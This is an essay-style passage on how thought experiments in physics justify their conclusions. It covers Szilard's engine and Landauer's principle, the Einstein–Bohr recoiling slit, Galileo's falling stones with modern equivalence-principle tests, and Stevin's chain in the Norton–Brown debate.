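The partition is central to Norton's case against Szilard. Szilard's followers treat it as massless and frictionless, so that moving it takes no energy. But a partition that light would shake with heat, like Smoluchowski's trapdoor. Its average energy of motion along its track is kT/2 whatever its mass, so its speed grows without limit as its mass shrinks towards zero. Holding it still takes a force that wastes energy. Norton calculates that for any such step to be even twenty times more likely to stay completed than to undo itself, it must create at least k ln 20, or about 3k, of entropy. That is more than four times the k ln 2 involved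 in the whole cycle, and the engine has several steps. In Norton's view, Szilard relied on random molecular motion to drive the engine but ignored it everywhere else.

The laboratory engines do not answer this objection. Cameras, computers and voltage sources do the demon's job and use vastly more energy than the particle gains. Toyabe and colleagues say that the second law holds once we count the equipment. They and Koski's team did confirm a narrower claim, that someone who knows where a particle is can use that knowledge to turn heat into work. According to *Experimental Realizations of Information Engines* (2025), many later builders have concentrated instead on getting more power or efficiency from such devices.

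### The cost of erasing a bit

Szilard thought that measurement by Maxwell's demon must create enough entropy to preserve the second law of thermodynamics. In 1982 the physicist Charles Bennett argued that the demon could in principle measure without creating entropy, but must create it when clearing its memory for the next cycle. He relied on Rolf Landauer's 1961 proposal that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

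Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, used a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre wide as a memory. A laser held the bead in water in one of two energy wells, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the memory, they lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead to the right by moving the water, and raised the barrier again, so that the bead ended up at 1 wherever it had started. They calculated the heat released from the bead's path because the amount was too small to measure directly. Single runs sometimes released less than Landauer's limit of kT ln 2, but as they slowed the erasure, the average fell towards the limit and not below it.

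Their method sometimes left the bead in the wrong well, which lowers the theoretical minimum. At a 90 per cent success rate, the minimum is only about 0.37 kT, so they had to correct their results to compare them with Landauer's figure. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, used a higher barrier, which made the erasure complete. They extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure and got 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, against a prediction of 0.69. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to either side. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT of work, close to the predicted zero.

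In the control, the particle ended up in a random well, so nobody could have recovered the original 0 or 1 from it. Losing a record therefore doesn't always require energy. In these experiments, the energy is needed to force the memory into a *known* state, whatever it contained before.

Norton rejects the claim that Bérut's team confirmed Landauer's principle. On his account, lowering the barrier creates entropy by letting the particle spread over both wells, and pushing the particle into one well then turns that entropy into heat. The control leaves out the push, so it does not count against this account. Norton objects that nobody has shown that every method of erasure must include the first step, which creates the entropy. Defenders reply that if erasure released no heat, Szilard's engine would break the second law. This assumes that the engine's other steps create no entropy, which Norton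 denies.

He is right that an experiment on one method of erasure cannot show that all methods use at least as much energy. An average well below the limit would have refuted Landauer, but it would also have contradicted the ordinary theory of gases, so few physicists can have expected it. Jun and colleagues overstate their result by presenting it as an answer to Maxwell's demon. Their calculation leaves out the energy used by the equipment, including the laser that lit their particle, which supplied more than 10¹⁸ times kT ln 2 every second.

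### The recoiling slit

When light passes through two narrow slits, it forms bright and dark stripes, called fringes, on a screen. The fringes appear even if the photons arrive one at a time, as long as nothing reveals which slit each photon went through. At a conference in Brussels in 1927, Einstein proposed a way to see the fringes and also learn each photon's path. The light first passes through a single slit that is free to move. This slit recoils downwards if the photon leaves towards the upper of the two slits, and upwards if it leaves towards the lower one. Measuring the recoil should reveal the path without disturbing the photon afterwards.

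According to *Bohr's complementarity* (2026), the proposal caught Bohr off guard, but he had an answer the next day. He treated the moving slit as subject to the uncertainty relation, like the photon. If the light has wavelength λ and the two paths leave the slit at a small angle θ to each other, the answer runs roughly like this:

1. A photon's momentum is h/λ, so the kicks for the two paths differ by about hθ/λ.
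2. To tell them apart, the experimenter must know the slit's momentum beforehand to better than hθ/λ.
3. The slit's position is then uncertain by at least about h ÷ (hθ/λ), which is λ/θ.
4. Moving the slit by λ/θ makes one path a full wavelength longer compared with the other, which shifts the fringes by one whole stripe. So the bright and dark stripes blur together.

For decades nobody could do this with an object light enough for the kick to matter. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Tunable Einstein-Bohr recoiling-slit gedankenexperiment at the quantum limit* that a one-gram mirror, even at its lowest possible energy, has a momentum uncertainty about 10¹¹ times a photon's momentum. Physicists had tried several substitutes. In one, a molecule emitted an electron and its two atoms served as the slits, but the experiment destroyed the incoming X-rays. In others, the path left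 traces in something other than the recoil.

In an experiment published in a journal in 2025, Zhang and colleagues used a single rubidium atom as the slit. They trapped it in a focused laser beam and cooled it until it was almost always in its lowest state of motion. A photon could bounce off the atom in either of two directions, and a half-silvered mirror recombined the two paths. Strengthening the trap confined the atom more tightly, which made its momentum less certain. They could vary the momentum uncertainty Δp from 0.78 to 1.60 times the photon's momentum p.

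Physicists measure how sharp fringes are by their visibility, which is 100 per cent if the dark stripes are completely dark and zero if there are no stripes. For this set-up quantum theory predicts a visibility of

e^(−p²/2Δp²).

This is about 44 per cent at the weakest grip, where the recoil reveals most about the path, and about 82 per cent at the strongest. The measured values followed the predicted curve but were slightly below it. The team traced the shortfall to leftover heat in the atom, measured that heat separately, and got closer agreement after allowing for it. Without this step, a critic could have attributed the whole effect to ordinary shaking, because a warm atom also blurs the fringes.

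Fedoseev, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Coherent and incoherent light scattering by single-atom wavepackets*, found that holding atoms in a trap made no difference to the scattered light's ability to interfere. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they held more than ten thousand atoms in a lattice of laser light, switched the lattice off, and compared the light that the atoms scattered before and after. The finding matters because Einstein's scenario did not include a trap, which could have absorbed part of the recoil and changed the result.

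The results of these experiments agreed well with Bohr's prediction, but the experiments did not test everything he and Einstein argued about. Zhang's team measured the fringes and relied on quantum theory to determine how much the atom's recoil could have revealed about each photon's path. They did not measure the recoil to find out which path each photon took. They plan to examine the atom's state and its link with the photon directly in future work.

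Zhang and colleagues also used a single atom, which everyone already expected to obey quantum theory. Einstein was imagining a piece of laboratory equipment, and Bohr's boldest step was to apply the uncertainty relation to it. An experiment on a single atom cannot show that this step was justified, though Zhang and colleagues hope to use heavier "slits" in future. *Squeezed-slit Bohr-Einstein Interferometer* (2026), by physicists in China, describes the next version, which changed the atom's state rather than its mass. It squeezes a rubidium atom's position below the uncertainty it has in its lowest state of motion, which increases the spread of its momentum and so hides more information about the path.

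### What the record leaves out

In 1952 Schrödinger wrote that physicists never experiment with just one electron or atom, and that imagining they do always has ridiculous consequences. Koski's experiment with one electron and Zhang's with one atom show that such a judgement can quickly go out of date. In both cases the obstacle was technical, but no improvement in cooling or lasers will let anyone travel beside a beam of light, or remove all the matter in the universe except two spheres and a cord. Only realizable thought experiments can be carried out, so their successes are little direct evidence about the rest. Generalizing from them would be like fishing with a two-inch net and concluding that no sea creature is shorter than two inches, an example Eddington gave in 1939.

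The thought experiments that get carried out are also a biased sample. Experimenters spend years on a project like Zhang's only if they have a good idea of what should happen, and here they had quantum theory, one of the best-tested theories in physics. Successes under those conditions are evidence that quantum theory is reliable, but only weak evidence that people are good at imagining what nature will do. The Bell tests are more informative because Einstein's side had a real chance of being right.

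The mistakes may generalize to unperformable thought experiments better than the successes do. Einstein assumed in 1911 that space near the Sun is flat, and in 1935 that a measurement here cannot affect a particle far away. If Norton is right, Szilard assumed that a partition can be kept still without any dissipation. Each assumption seemed too ordinary to need defending, and the vivid parts of the scenario drew attention away from it. Unperformable thought experiments probably contain similar assumptions. Where their conclusions are testable, as with Einstein's chest, an observation may still reveal the mistake. Otherwise someone has to find it by reasoning, as Norton did with the partition.

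## Does Galileo's argument prove that all bodies fall alike?

Philosophers have searched harder for hidden assumptions in Galileo's argument about falling bodies than in most other thought experiments. Brown counts it as platonic because he thinks it both refuted the theory that heavier bodies fall faster and established that all bodies fall alike. The argument is much stronger against the old theory than in support of the new one, and Galileo claimed less for it than Brown does.

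### The contradiction

In Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638), three characters discuss a rule they attribute to Aristotle, that bodies fall through the same medium at speeds proportional to their weights. Sagredo says he has tested this, and that a cannonball of a hundred pounds or more lands less than a hand's span ahead of a half-pound musket ball. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, offers to refute the rule "even without further experiment". He imagines tying together a large stone that falls with a speed of 8 and a small one that falls with a speed of 4.

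1. The small stone holds the large one back, and the large one hurries the small one along, so the pair falls at a speed between 4 and 8.
2. The pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's rule it falls faster than 8. (If speed is strictly proportional to weight, the stones weigh 8 and 4 in some unit, the pair weighs 12, and it falls at 12.)
3. Nothing can fall both slower and faster than 8.

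Aristotle's rule does not produce this contradiction alone. Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on free falling Bodies*, writes out the premises in symbols. In words, they are:

- A heavier body falls faster than a lighter one.
- A fast body joined to a slow one falls at a speed between their separate speeds.
- Two joined bodies make one body with their combined weight.
- Some bodies are heavier than others.

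These cannot all be true, but logic does not determine which one to give up. Galileo gives up the first. An Aristotelian can keep it by rejecting another premise that Galileo needs, and which one depends on whether the tied stones are one body or two. If they are one, that body has its own natural speed, above 8, and contains no separate slow stone to hold it back. If they are two, no falling body weighs 12.

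The Aristotelian now needs a rule for when two bodies become one, and Schrenk finds a candidate in Galileo's own text. Simplicio, the defender of Aristotle, objects that the small stone adds weight to the large one and so ought to speed it up. Salviati replies that it adds weight only when the stones are at rest. A load presses on your shoulders while you hold it up, but not if you fall along with it, just as you can't spear a man who runs away as fast as you chase him. So an Aristotelian could claim that stones joined at rest become one body, while stones joined in mid-fall remain two. Dropping stones from a tower a few times would refute this strange rule, but the refutation would then depend on an experiment.

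Salviati's reply also casts doubt on his own second step, because if the small stone adds no weight during the fall, the pair is no heavier than the large stone. The problem is resolved by distinguishing two meanings of "weight": the Earth's pull on a stone, and the pressure of one stone on the other. The pressure disappears in free fall, but the Earth still pulls on both stones and the two pulls add up, which is all the second step needs.

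Simon Blackburn's version, which Schrenk quotes, makes the Aristotelian's position look worse. A heavy dumbbell is falling while its connecting rod gets thinner and thinner until it breaks. At that moment one heavy body becomes two light ones, but it is incredible that the break would greatly change their speed. Schrenk answers that something incredible can still be free of contradiction. He is right, but few scientific theories could be refuted if their defenders were allowed to believe things like this, so Galileo's destructive step succeeds about as well as refutations in physics usually do.

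In *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), Gendler argues that reasoning about particular things in an imagined scenario can justify a conclusion that a straightforward argument from the same information would not. The question of one body or two suggests how this could work. The Aristotelian's escape is open in theory, but someone who pictures two stones tied together with string is likely to find that she already believes that how we count them makes no difference to how fast they fall.

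### Why equal fall does not follow

If Aristotle's rule is false, then *some* heavier body does not fall faster than some lighter one. This is much weaker than the claim that all bodies fall alike. Schrenk gets closer to that claim by applying the same argument to the opposite rule, that lighter bodies fall faster. Under that rule, the tied pair would have to fall both slower than either stone and at a speed between theirs, which is impossible. If we also assume that nature fixes the speed of every body in the same way, the only remaining possibility is that bodies of all weights fall at the same speed.

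Norton identifies the missing assumption more exactly, as the claim that a body's speed depends on its weight and on nothing else. With this assumption, the constructive step needs no contradiction at all:

1. Two identical stones that each weigh 4 fall side by side at the same speed.
2. Tying them together changes nothing, so the pair falls at that speed too.
3. The pair weighs 8.
4. If weight alone determines speed, every body that weighs 8 falls as fast as every body that weighs 4.

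Adding more stones extends the result to 12, 16 and so on. Galileo reasoned about two bricks in much this way in notes he wrote against the critic Antonio Rocco in about 1634. Palmieri (2005), in *Spuntar lo scoglio più duro*, uses these notes to trace how Galileo's thinking developed.

The assumption about weight is false in air, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a medium resists a falling body with a force kv, where v is the body's speed and k depends on its size and shape. The body speeds up until the resistance equals its weight, mg = kv, and then falls steadily at mg/k. When two bodies are tied together, their weights add up. Their resistances do too, provided neither disturbs the flow around the other, so the pair falls at

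v = (m₁ + m₂)g/(k₁ + k₂).

This is an average of the two separate speeds, weighted by k₁ and k₂, so it always lies between them. If Galileo's stones have masses of 8 and 4 and the same size and shape, then in units where g/k is 1, they fall at 8 and 4 separately and at 12/2 = 6 together.

So the pair falls at a speed between 4 and 8, just as Salviati said, and there is no contradiction. Yet the two stones fall at different speeds, in exact proportion to their weights. Fine dust settling in still air comes close to this. A speck twice as dense as another of the same size sinks about twice as fast. Aristotle's rule fails only for the tied pair, which weighs more than the large stone but also meets more resistance.

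The stones in this calculation must be of different materials, since they are the same size but differ in mass. But bodies of the same material can also fall unequally in a medium. El Skaf reports a criticism by David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg, who ask whether the two bodies are merely tied together or melted into one. For tiny drops such as those in clouds, air resistance is proportional to the radius, so a drop with twice the radius of another has eight times the mass and twice the resistance, and falls four times as fast. If the two could be tied together, they would fall at (8 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 3 times the smaller drop's speed, which is between their separate speeds, as Salviati's first step requires. But if they merge, the new drop has 9 times the smaller drop's mass and only about 2.08 times its radius, so it falls about 4.3 times as fast as the smaller drop. This is faster than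 either drop fell alone, so Salviati's first step fails for the merged drop.

In 2007 Atkinson and Peijnenburg called Galileo's argument "unparalleled, one of the best" as a destructive thought experiment, but said it has a serious flaw as a constructive one, because it rests on the hidden assumption that weight alone determines the rate of fall. Atkinson had been harsher in 2001, when he held that Galileo was wrong to think he had demolished Aristotle's view by pure thought.

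### Taking away the air

The argument fails even in a vacuum, because mass has two roles in Newton's mechanics. A body's *gravitational* mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it, and its *inertial* mass determines how hard it is to accelerate. In a vacuum, a body's acceleration is g multiplied by its gravitational mass and divided by its inertial mass.

Suppose Galileo's stones have gravitational masses of 8 and 4, but each has an inertial mass of 1. Dropped separately in a vacuum, they accelerate at 8g and 4g. Tied together, they have a gravitational mass of 12 and an inertial mass of 2, so they accelerate at 6g. The arithmetic is the same as before, with inertia in place of resistance. This imaginary world contains no contradiction, yet its bodies fall unequally even without air. In the real world the two masses seem to be proportional in every material, but we can't learn that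 from Galileo's thought experiment.

The argument is much stronger for two stones of the same material falling in a vacuum. A large block is then just several small blocks side by side, and if joining them does not change the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass, the large block falls just as the small ones do.

Galileo has Salviati conclude that a large body falls exactly as fast as a small one if the two have the same specific gravity, that is, if equal volumes of them weigh the same. Sagredo later repeats the restriction and adds that he hardly thinks Salviati wants him to believe that a cork ball falls as fast as a lead one.

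### What Galileo used the argument for

Many philosophers have left this restriction out, but El Skaf thinks it explains the purpose of the thought experiment. He distinguishes three things that could make one body fall faster than another: its absolute weight (how much it weighs in total), its specific weight (how much it weighs for its volume), and the resistance of the medium. Two stones of the same material and shape have the same specific weight and meet nearly the same kind of resistance, so the only important difference between them is absolute weight. On El Skaf's reading, the thought experiment rules out absolute weight as a cause and leaves open the effect of specific weight.

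Galileo's early work is strong evidence for this reading. He first wrote down the argument in about 1590, in the unpublished manuscript *De Motu*. He then believed that a body's speed is proportional to its specific weight minus that of the medium, so that lead would fall faster than wood even in a vacuum. He gave the example of two bodies with specific weights of 8 and 6, which fall at speeds of 4 and 2 through a medium with a specific weight of 4. If we tie equal volumes of them together, the pair has an average specific weight of 7 and falls at 3, between their separate speeds. The early theory therefore passes the test that Aristotle's rule fails. As Palmieri points out, Galileo considered the thought experiment compatible with a law of fall that he later rejected.

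Galileo needed observations to get from there to equal fall for all materials. Galili notes that he went on to empirical arguments even though Simplicio was ready to accept the refutation of Aristotle. Galileo first addresses the fact that when a hundred-pound ball and a one-pound ball fall 100 cubits, the larger lands about two finger-breadths ahead. Salviati asks Simplicio not to hide Aristotle's error of ninety-nine cubits behind those two fingers. Salviati later attributes the difference to the roughness of the balls' surfaces, which affects the small ball more because it has more surface for its weight.

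Salviati next compares how metals fall in different media. In mercury, gold sinks while other metals float. In air, after a fall of 100 cubits, a gold ball is less than four fingers ahead of a copper one. The differences in speed shrink as the medium gets thinner, so he considers it "highly probable" that they would vanish in a vacuum.

El Skaf and Palmieri object that the early theory also predicts that speeds get closer in proportion as the medium gets thinner, though they never become equal. If two bodies have specific weights of 30 and 10, their speeds are 22 and 2 in a medium of 8, a ratio of 11 to 1. The ratio falls to about 3.2 to 1 in a medium of 1, and to 3 to 1 in a vacuum. This is a good objection to relying on the trend alone. But the early theory also implies that gold falls more than twice as fast as copper in air, while Galileo's figure for gold's lead, four fingers in 100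 cubits, is only about one part in 600. If that figure is even roughly right, it counts heavily against the early theory, whatever happens in other media. Galileo had already admitted in *De Motu* that anyone who made a test would not find the ratios he predicted.

Galileo's last argument compares a lump of lead with an inflated bladder of the same size. Over the first few cubits the lead is not even twice as fast, but over a very long fall it might cover a hundred miles while the bladder covers one. Salviati argues that the specific weights cannot make the gap grow, because they stay the same throughout. Simplicio objects that the medium stays the same too. Salviati answers that its resistance increases with speed, until it balances the weight and the body stops accelerating. This explains the growing gap, but it does not rule out that the material also has a small, constant effect. To look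 for such an effect, Galileo turned to pendulums with equal bobs of different materials. A pendulum repeats a short fall many times, which makes a tiny difference easier to see.

### Is the new law simply obvious?

Brown can accept all these calculations, because he does not claim that the new law follows by logic. Schrenk quotes him as writing that once Aristotle's theory is ruled out, "the right account is now obvious". In Brown's view, we see at once that all bodies fall at the same speed, without deducing it from the contradiction or from old data.

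In 1590, however, Galileo considered the same scenario and the same contradiction, and a different law seemed right to him. Brown allows that such insight is fallible, so one mistake does not refute him. But he then needs a way to distinguish seeing a law from only thinking one sees it, and Galileo used falling balls and pendulums to do that. Modern readers' intuitions are also weak evidence, since most of them learned the answer at school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes James McAllister's view that a thought experiment has evidential significance "only historically and locally", where people accept the premises that give it this status. It does seem obvious without a physics lesson that two identical bricks falling side by side would not fall faster if someone tied them together, but that is a narrower claim.

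### What experiment adds

Physicists call the claim that all bodies fall alike under gravity the weak equivalence principle. They measure departures from it with the Eötvös ratio,

η = 2(a₁ − a₂)/(a₁ + a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the accelerations of two bodies in free fall at the same place. It is approximately the difference between their ratios of gravitational to inertial mass. For the imaginary stones that accelerate at 8g and 4g it would be 2/3, and if the principle is exactly true it is always zero. The ratio is named after the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös, who with his colleagues tested the principle to about 5 parts in a billion in the early twentieth century.

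The most precise test so far is the French satellite MICROSCOPE, which orbited the Earth from 2016 to 2018. Touboul, Métris and colleagues (2022), in *MICROSCOPE mission*, give its final result. The satellite carried two hollow cylinders, one inside the other, made of a platinum alloy and a titanium alloy. Electric forces held them in place, and if one cylinder had tended to fall faster, it would have taken a different force to keep them together. The result was

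η = (−1.5 ± 2.3 ± 1.5) × 10⁻¹⁵,

where the first uncertainty is statistical and the second is a limit on systematic errors. This is consistent with zero. In a fall of 100 cubits, or about 50 metres, a difference of this size would put one body ahead by roughly a thousandth of the width of an atom.

The phrase "at the same place" matters because gravity weakens with height. Near the ground, a body that starts ten metres above another accelerates about three millionths less, even in a vacuum. The centres of the MICROSCOPE cylinders were about 0.02 millimetres apart along the axis of measurement. Even this gap could produce a difference in acceleration more than a thousand times larger than the uncertainty in the final result, so the team had to measure the misalignment in orbit and correct for it.

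The satellite also carried a second pair of cylinders, both of platinum alloy, with masses of about 0.4 and 1.36 kilograms. Galileo's argument is about bodies like these, which differ in weight but not in material. Touboul and colleagues used this pair as a reference, to check the instrument for false signals, and found a difference of (0.0 ± 1.1) × 10⁻¹⁵, not counting systematic errors. The platinum and titanium pair tested whether bodies of different materials fall alike, which the thought experiment leaves open.

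Even for bodies of the same material, the argument assumes that joining them does not change how they fall, and this is false in some rival theories of gravity. In those theories, the energy of a body's own gravity falls differently from the rest of it, so a planet would fall slightly differently from the rocks that formed it. Astronomers can test this by bouncing laser light off the Moon to see whether the Earth and Moon fall alike towards the Sun. Touboul and colleagues cite 48 years of such measurements, with a precision of about 7 parts in 10¹⁴.

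In a newer test using single atoms, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-orbit Test of the Weak Equivalence Principle with Atom Interferometry*, compared rubidium-85 and rubidium-87 aboard the China Space Station. Laser pulses sent each atom along two paths at once and brought the paths back together, producing a pattern of stripes that shifts with the atom's acceleration. From 280 days of data, they found η = (−3.1 ± 4.6) × 10⁻⁷, which is also consistent with zero. This result is about a thousand times more precise than earlier tests with atoms in weightless conditions, but more than a hundred million times less precise than MICROSCOPE. The test is useful mainly because it shows that such an instrument can work in orbit for months, and longer periods of undisturbed fall could eventually make tests with atoms far more precise.

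Physicists keep testing the principle because they have reasons to think it might fail. Touboul and colleagues explain that string theories tend to include undiscovered particles that would exert an extra, very weak force, which could make different materials fall at very slightly different rates. Salviati's argument cannot rule out such a force, because a piece of platinum tied to a piece of titanium would fall at a rate between those of the two metals.

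## Does the justification come from argument or from direct insight?

Anyone can drop two stones from a tower, so it is hard to tell how much of our confidence in Galileo's result comes from his reasoning. Stevin's chain is a clearer case because it needs a frictionless prism, which nobody will ever make. Almost everyone who follows Stevin's reasoning still accepts the law he drew from it. Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that thought experiments like this one are arguments from things we already know. Brown argues in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* that in a few thought experiments the mind perceives a law of nature directly. Both titles use "empiricism" to mean the view that all knowledge of the world comes from experience.

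### Stevin's fourteen spheres

Stevin's 1586 argument in *Inclined plane* uses a closed loop of fourteen equal spheres strung around an upright triangle with a level base. One sloping side is twice as long as the other, so four spheres lie on the long side and two on the short side. The other eight hang below, and by symmetry four of them add to the pull on each side. If the four spheres on the long side pulled harder than the two on the short side, eight spheres would outpull six and the loop would roll forever, which Stevin calls "absurd". A stronger pull on the short side would be equally absurd. So the eight balance the six, and removing four hanging spheres from each side leaves four balancing two.

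Stevin assumes that perpetual motion is impossible when he rejects the endless rolling. He assumes that the hanging part is symmetric when he adds four spheres to each side and again when he subtracts them. This symmetry requires a level base, because a string that hangs between two points at different heights pulls harder on the higher one.

Since four spheres balance two, a single body of weight 2 on the long side balances a body of weight 1 on the short side. If the short side is vertical, the lighter body hangs from the top. The force needed to hold a body on a slope is therefore its weight times the slope's height divided by the slope's length. A 100-kilogram block on a slope twice as long as it is high needs a 50-kilogram counterweight. On level ground the height is zero, and Stevin concluded that a wagon there does not need even "the force of a fly" beyond what overcomes friction and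 other obstacles.

Van Dyck points out in *Causality and the Reduction to Art of Simon Stevin’s Mechanics* that Stevin excludes only perpetual motion that starts by itself. A ban on all perpetual motion would be too broad, because without friction a loop that someone had set moving would never stop. A heavy body that is free to move sinks until its centre of gravity reaches a position where it can rest. A string of spheres that started moving by itself and never reached such a position would be unlike any heavy body we know. The nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell thought that Stevin would probably have defended his premise in much this way.

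### Norton's argument view

According to Norton, pure thought cannot produce knowledge of nature. It can only transform what we already know, and argument is the only way he knows to do this that preserves truth or is likely to. Stevin's proof fits this view well. Its premise that heavy things do not set themselves moving forever comes from experience, and the rest is counting and subtraction. The picture adds details that do not affect the conclusion, since three hundred brass beads would do as well as fourteen spheres. In his earlier work, Norton held that every thought experiment must include such irrelevant details and a hypothetical or counterfactual situation.

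John Norton makes two claims, and someone could accept one without the other. The first, about justification, is that anyone can reconstruct any thought experiment as an argument from stated or unstated assumptions, and that we should believe its conclusion only as far as that argument supports it. The second, about psychology, is that a person who performs a thought experiment is carrying out an argument, perhaps a shortened one with some premises left out. He allows the argument to be inductive or informal, although critics have often reported that he requires strict deduction.

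Norton admits that the psychological claim is partly a matter for psychologists. His main reason for the claim is that thought experiments seem able to establish exactly what arguments can. Similarly, if a clairvoyant never told us anything that wasn't in our school yearbook, we would suspect that she had read it.

His *reliability thesis* is a separate claim that does not assume empiricism. The thesis is that if people can use thought experiments reliably, then thought experiments must be arguments, or at least we must be able to reconstruct them as arguments. We might trust an oracle with a long record of correct predictions even if we had no idea how it worked. Thought experiments have no such record, because supporters of nearly every theory, true or false, have found some in their favour. So some mark must distinguish the good ones. Norton thinks this mark has to lie within the thought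 experiment, because a reader can judge one from a written account without knowing who wrote it or when. Good thought experiments must also share the mark while their details vary, just as Einstein's chest could be made of wood or steel. Norton calls a shared form with replaceable content a logic, in a very broad sense of the word.

If Norton is right, a thought experiment can justify its conclusion even if nobody can perform it, because an argument needs only true premises and good inferences. In Stevin's case, friction would make a real prism a poor test. Suppose the short side is vertical and a 2-kilogram block lies on the long side. Without friction, only a 1-kilogram counterweight will hold the block still. If friction can supply a force of up to a tenth of the force pressing the block against the slope, any counterweight from 0.83 to 1.17 kilograms will hold it still. Friction might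 also keep a loop of chain still on a rough prism even if Stevin's law were false.

Being impossible to perform can still undermine a thought experiment's justification indirectly, when the scenario is so unlike anything people have observed that they have no grounds for believing the premises. Mach made this objection to Newton's thought experiment about two spheres in an otherwise empty universe.

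### Thought experiments that disagree

Norton proposes a test for any theory of how thought experiments justify their conclusions. Sometimes two thought experiments support opposite results. A good theory must explain what went wrong inside the one that failed. Knowing from some other source that its conclusion is false is not enough.

One of Norton's pairs of opposing thought experiments concerns whether the universe is finite. The first is based on Aristotle's argument that an infinite universe could not rotate. In Norton's version, a pointer extends from the centre of the universe to infinity and turns steadily. Suppose an infinitely long straight line passes one metre from the centre. While the pointer is parallel to the line, they do not meet. When the pointer has turned 10 degrees towards the line, it crosses the line 5.8 metres from the centre. But it had already crossed the line 57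 metres out at 1 degree, and 573 metres out at a tenth of a degree. Since there is no angle at which the pointer first crosses the line, Aristotle's reasoning implies that it never does, which is impossible. In the second thought experiment, Archytas imagines reaching out a hand at the edge of the universe, which supports the opposite conclusion, that the universe is not finite.

Aristotle's argument contains the false premise that there must be a first angle at which the lines cross. There is no smallest angle greater than zero, just as there is no smallest positive number. The argument from the edge fails too, because a finite space need not have an edge. One of the two conclusions must be true, but neither thought experiment gives a good reason to believe its conclusion.

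Another disagreement concerns a disk spinning so fast that its rim moves at 60 per cent of the speed of light. According to special relativity, a measuring rod moving lengthwise at that speed shrinks to 80 per cent of its length, while a rod moving sideways does not shrink. Einstein imagined someone on the disk laying rods along its rim and across its diameter. The rods on the rim are shorter, so it takes more of them to go around, and the circumference comes out at 1.25 times π times the diameter. Joseph Petzoldt suggested treating the disk as a set of nested rings. Each ring would shrink along its rim but not across it, giving a circumference of 0.8 times π times the diameter. Norton argues that Petzoldt's version fails because nobody can set a rigid ring spinning and keep it rigid, since the ring would shatter as it began to contract.

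In a third version, someone copies marks from the spinning disk onto a sheet of tracing paper that does not spin. Figures on the paper obey ordinary geometry, which shows nothing about the disk's geometry, though it seems to show that it is ordinary too. If the marks are one rod apart on the disk, those around the rim will be closer together on the paper than those along a radius, and counting them gives Einstein's answer.

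Norton's third example is about a helicopter. The lift from a rotor equals the mass of air it moves each second multiplied by the speed it gives that air. Doubling the rotor's radius quadruples the area it sweeps. If the rotor also turns half as fast, and its blades are shaped so that the air speed halves too, it moves twice the mass of air at half the speed, and the lift is unchanged. After ten doublings, the rotor is 1,024 times as wide, turns at 1/1,024 of its original rate and provides the same lift. Continuing forever leads to an infinitely wide rotor that does not turn but still lifts the helicopter. Yet a rotor that does not turn provides no lift, and making it infinitely wide should not change that.

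Norton blames the assumption that endless doubling leads to a physically possible system. Lift requires a current of air, and in the limit there is none. Stevin's frictionless prism is also a limit, but there is more reason to trust it because the results with friction approach the result without it. For the 2-kilogram block, reducing the coefficient of friction from 0.1 to 0.01 narrows the range of possible counterweights to between 0.98 and 1.02 kilograms. As friction falls further, the range closes in on 1 kilogram, which is the answer for a frictionless prism. The rotor's lift, however, stays the same at every doubling and vanishes only in the limit.

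Another of Norton's examples of error involves a rod and a slot, each one metre long at rest. The rod flies lengthwise at 87 per cent of the speed of light, just above a thin sheet that contains the slot, and drifts slowly down towards it. To someone at rest beside the sheet, the rod has shrunk to half a metre and passes through easily. To someone riding on the rod, the slot has shrunk to half a metre, so the rod seems too long. The rod cannot both pass through and fail to. The error is to conclude from this that moving things do not really shrink, a conclusion Einstein was already arguing against in 1911.

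The mistake is assuming that the two observers agree about which events happen at the same time. For the observer beside the sheet, both ends of the rod go through the slot at once. For the rider, the front end goes through about three nanoseconds before the back end, and in that time the slot moves 75 centimetres towards the back of the rod. A metre-long rod can therefore get through a half-metre slot.

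Norton's approach works well in all these cases because each failure comes from a premise that someone can identify and reject. But writing out the premises does not show which one is false. Finding the mistake about the rod took a good understanding of relativity.

### Brown's Platonism

Brown argues that the experimenter in a real experiment starts from a perception and some background knowledge and arrives at a result. This may take a lot of calculation, but at some point somebody has to look at a thermometer or a piece of litmus paper. Brown thinks some thought experiments have the same structure, except that the perception does not use the senses. He and Norton agree that a thinker "sees" a chain or a falling ball in the imagination, but only Brown believes that she may also see a law of nature.

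To explain how this could happen, he first needs an account of what a law is. On the view he attributes to David Hume, a law is just a regularity that people have noticed and come to expect. But suppose every book that is ever in Bob's office happens to be in English. That would be a regularity, and visitors might come to expect it, but it would not be a law of nature.

Brown prefers an account that David Armstrong, Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley developed independently in the 1970s, in which laws are relations between *universals*. A universal is a property that many things can share, such as being a raven or being black. If it is a law that all Fs are Gs, then the property F necessitates the property G, which Armstrong writes as N(F, G). This entails that every F is a G, but the reverse does not hold, because every F might be a G by accident. The relation is contingent, so in another possible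 world F might necessitate something else. In Tooley's version, which Brown adopts, universals exist outside space and time.

Brown then draws on the logician Kurt Gödel, who believed that sets exist independently of us and that we have something like a perception of them, since the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". Brown concludes that if Gödel is right that we can perceive some abstract things and Tooley is right that laws of nature are abstract things, then we might be able to perceive laws too. He thinks this may be what happens in a few thought experiments. His favourite is Galileo's, because he thinks it led to a new law without new data and the law is not a truth of logic.

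Stevin's chain is less favourable to Brown than Galileo's stones, and Brown does not use it as his example of a priori knowledge. He cites the impossibility of perpetual motion as an example of the background information that thought experiments often use. But a Platonist could make a stronger case. Grundmann observes that someone can know the closed chain will stay still without relying on the general claim that perpetual motion does not exist. This seems right, since many people who have never thought about perpetual motion would say at once that the chain will not move. Perhaps people believe the general claim because of cases like this one.

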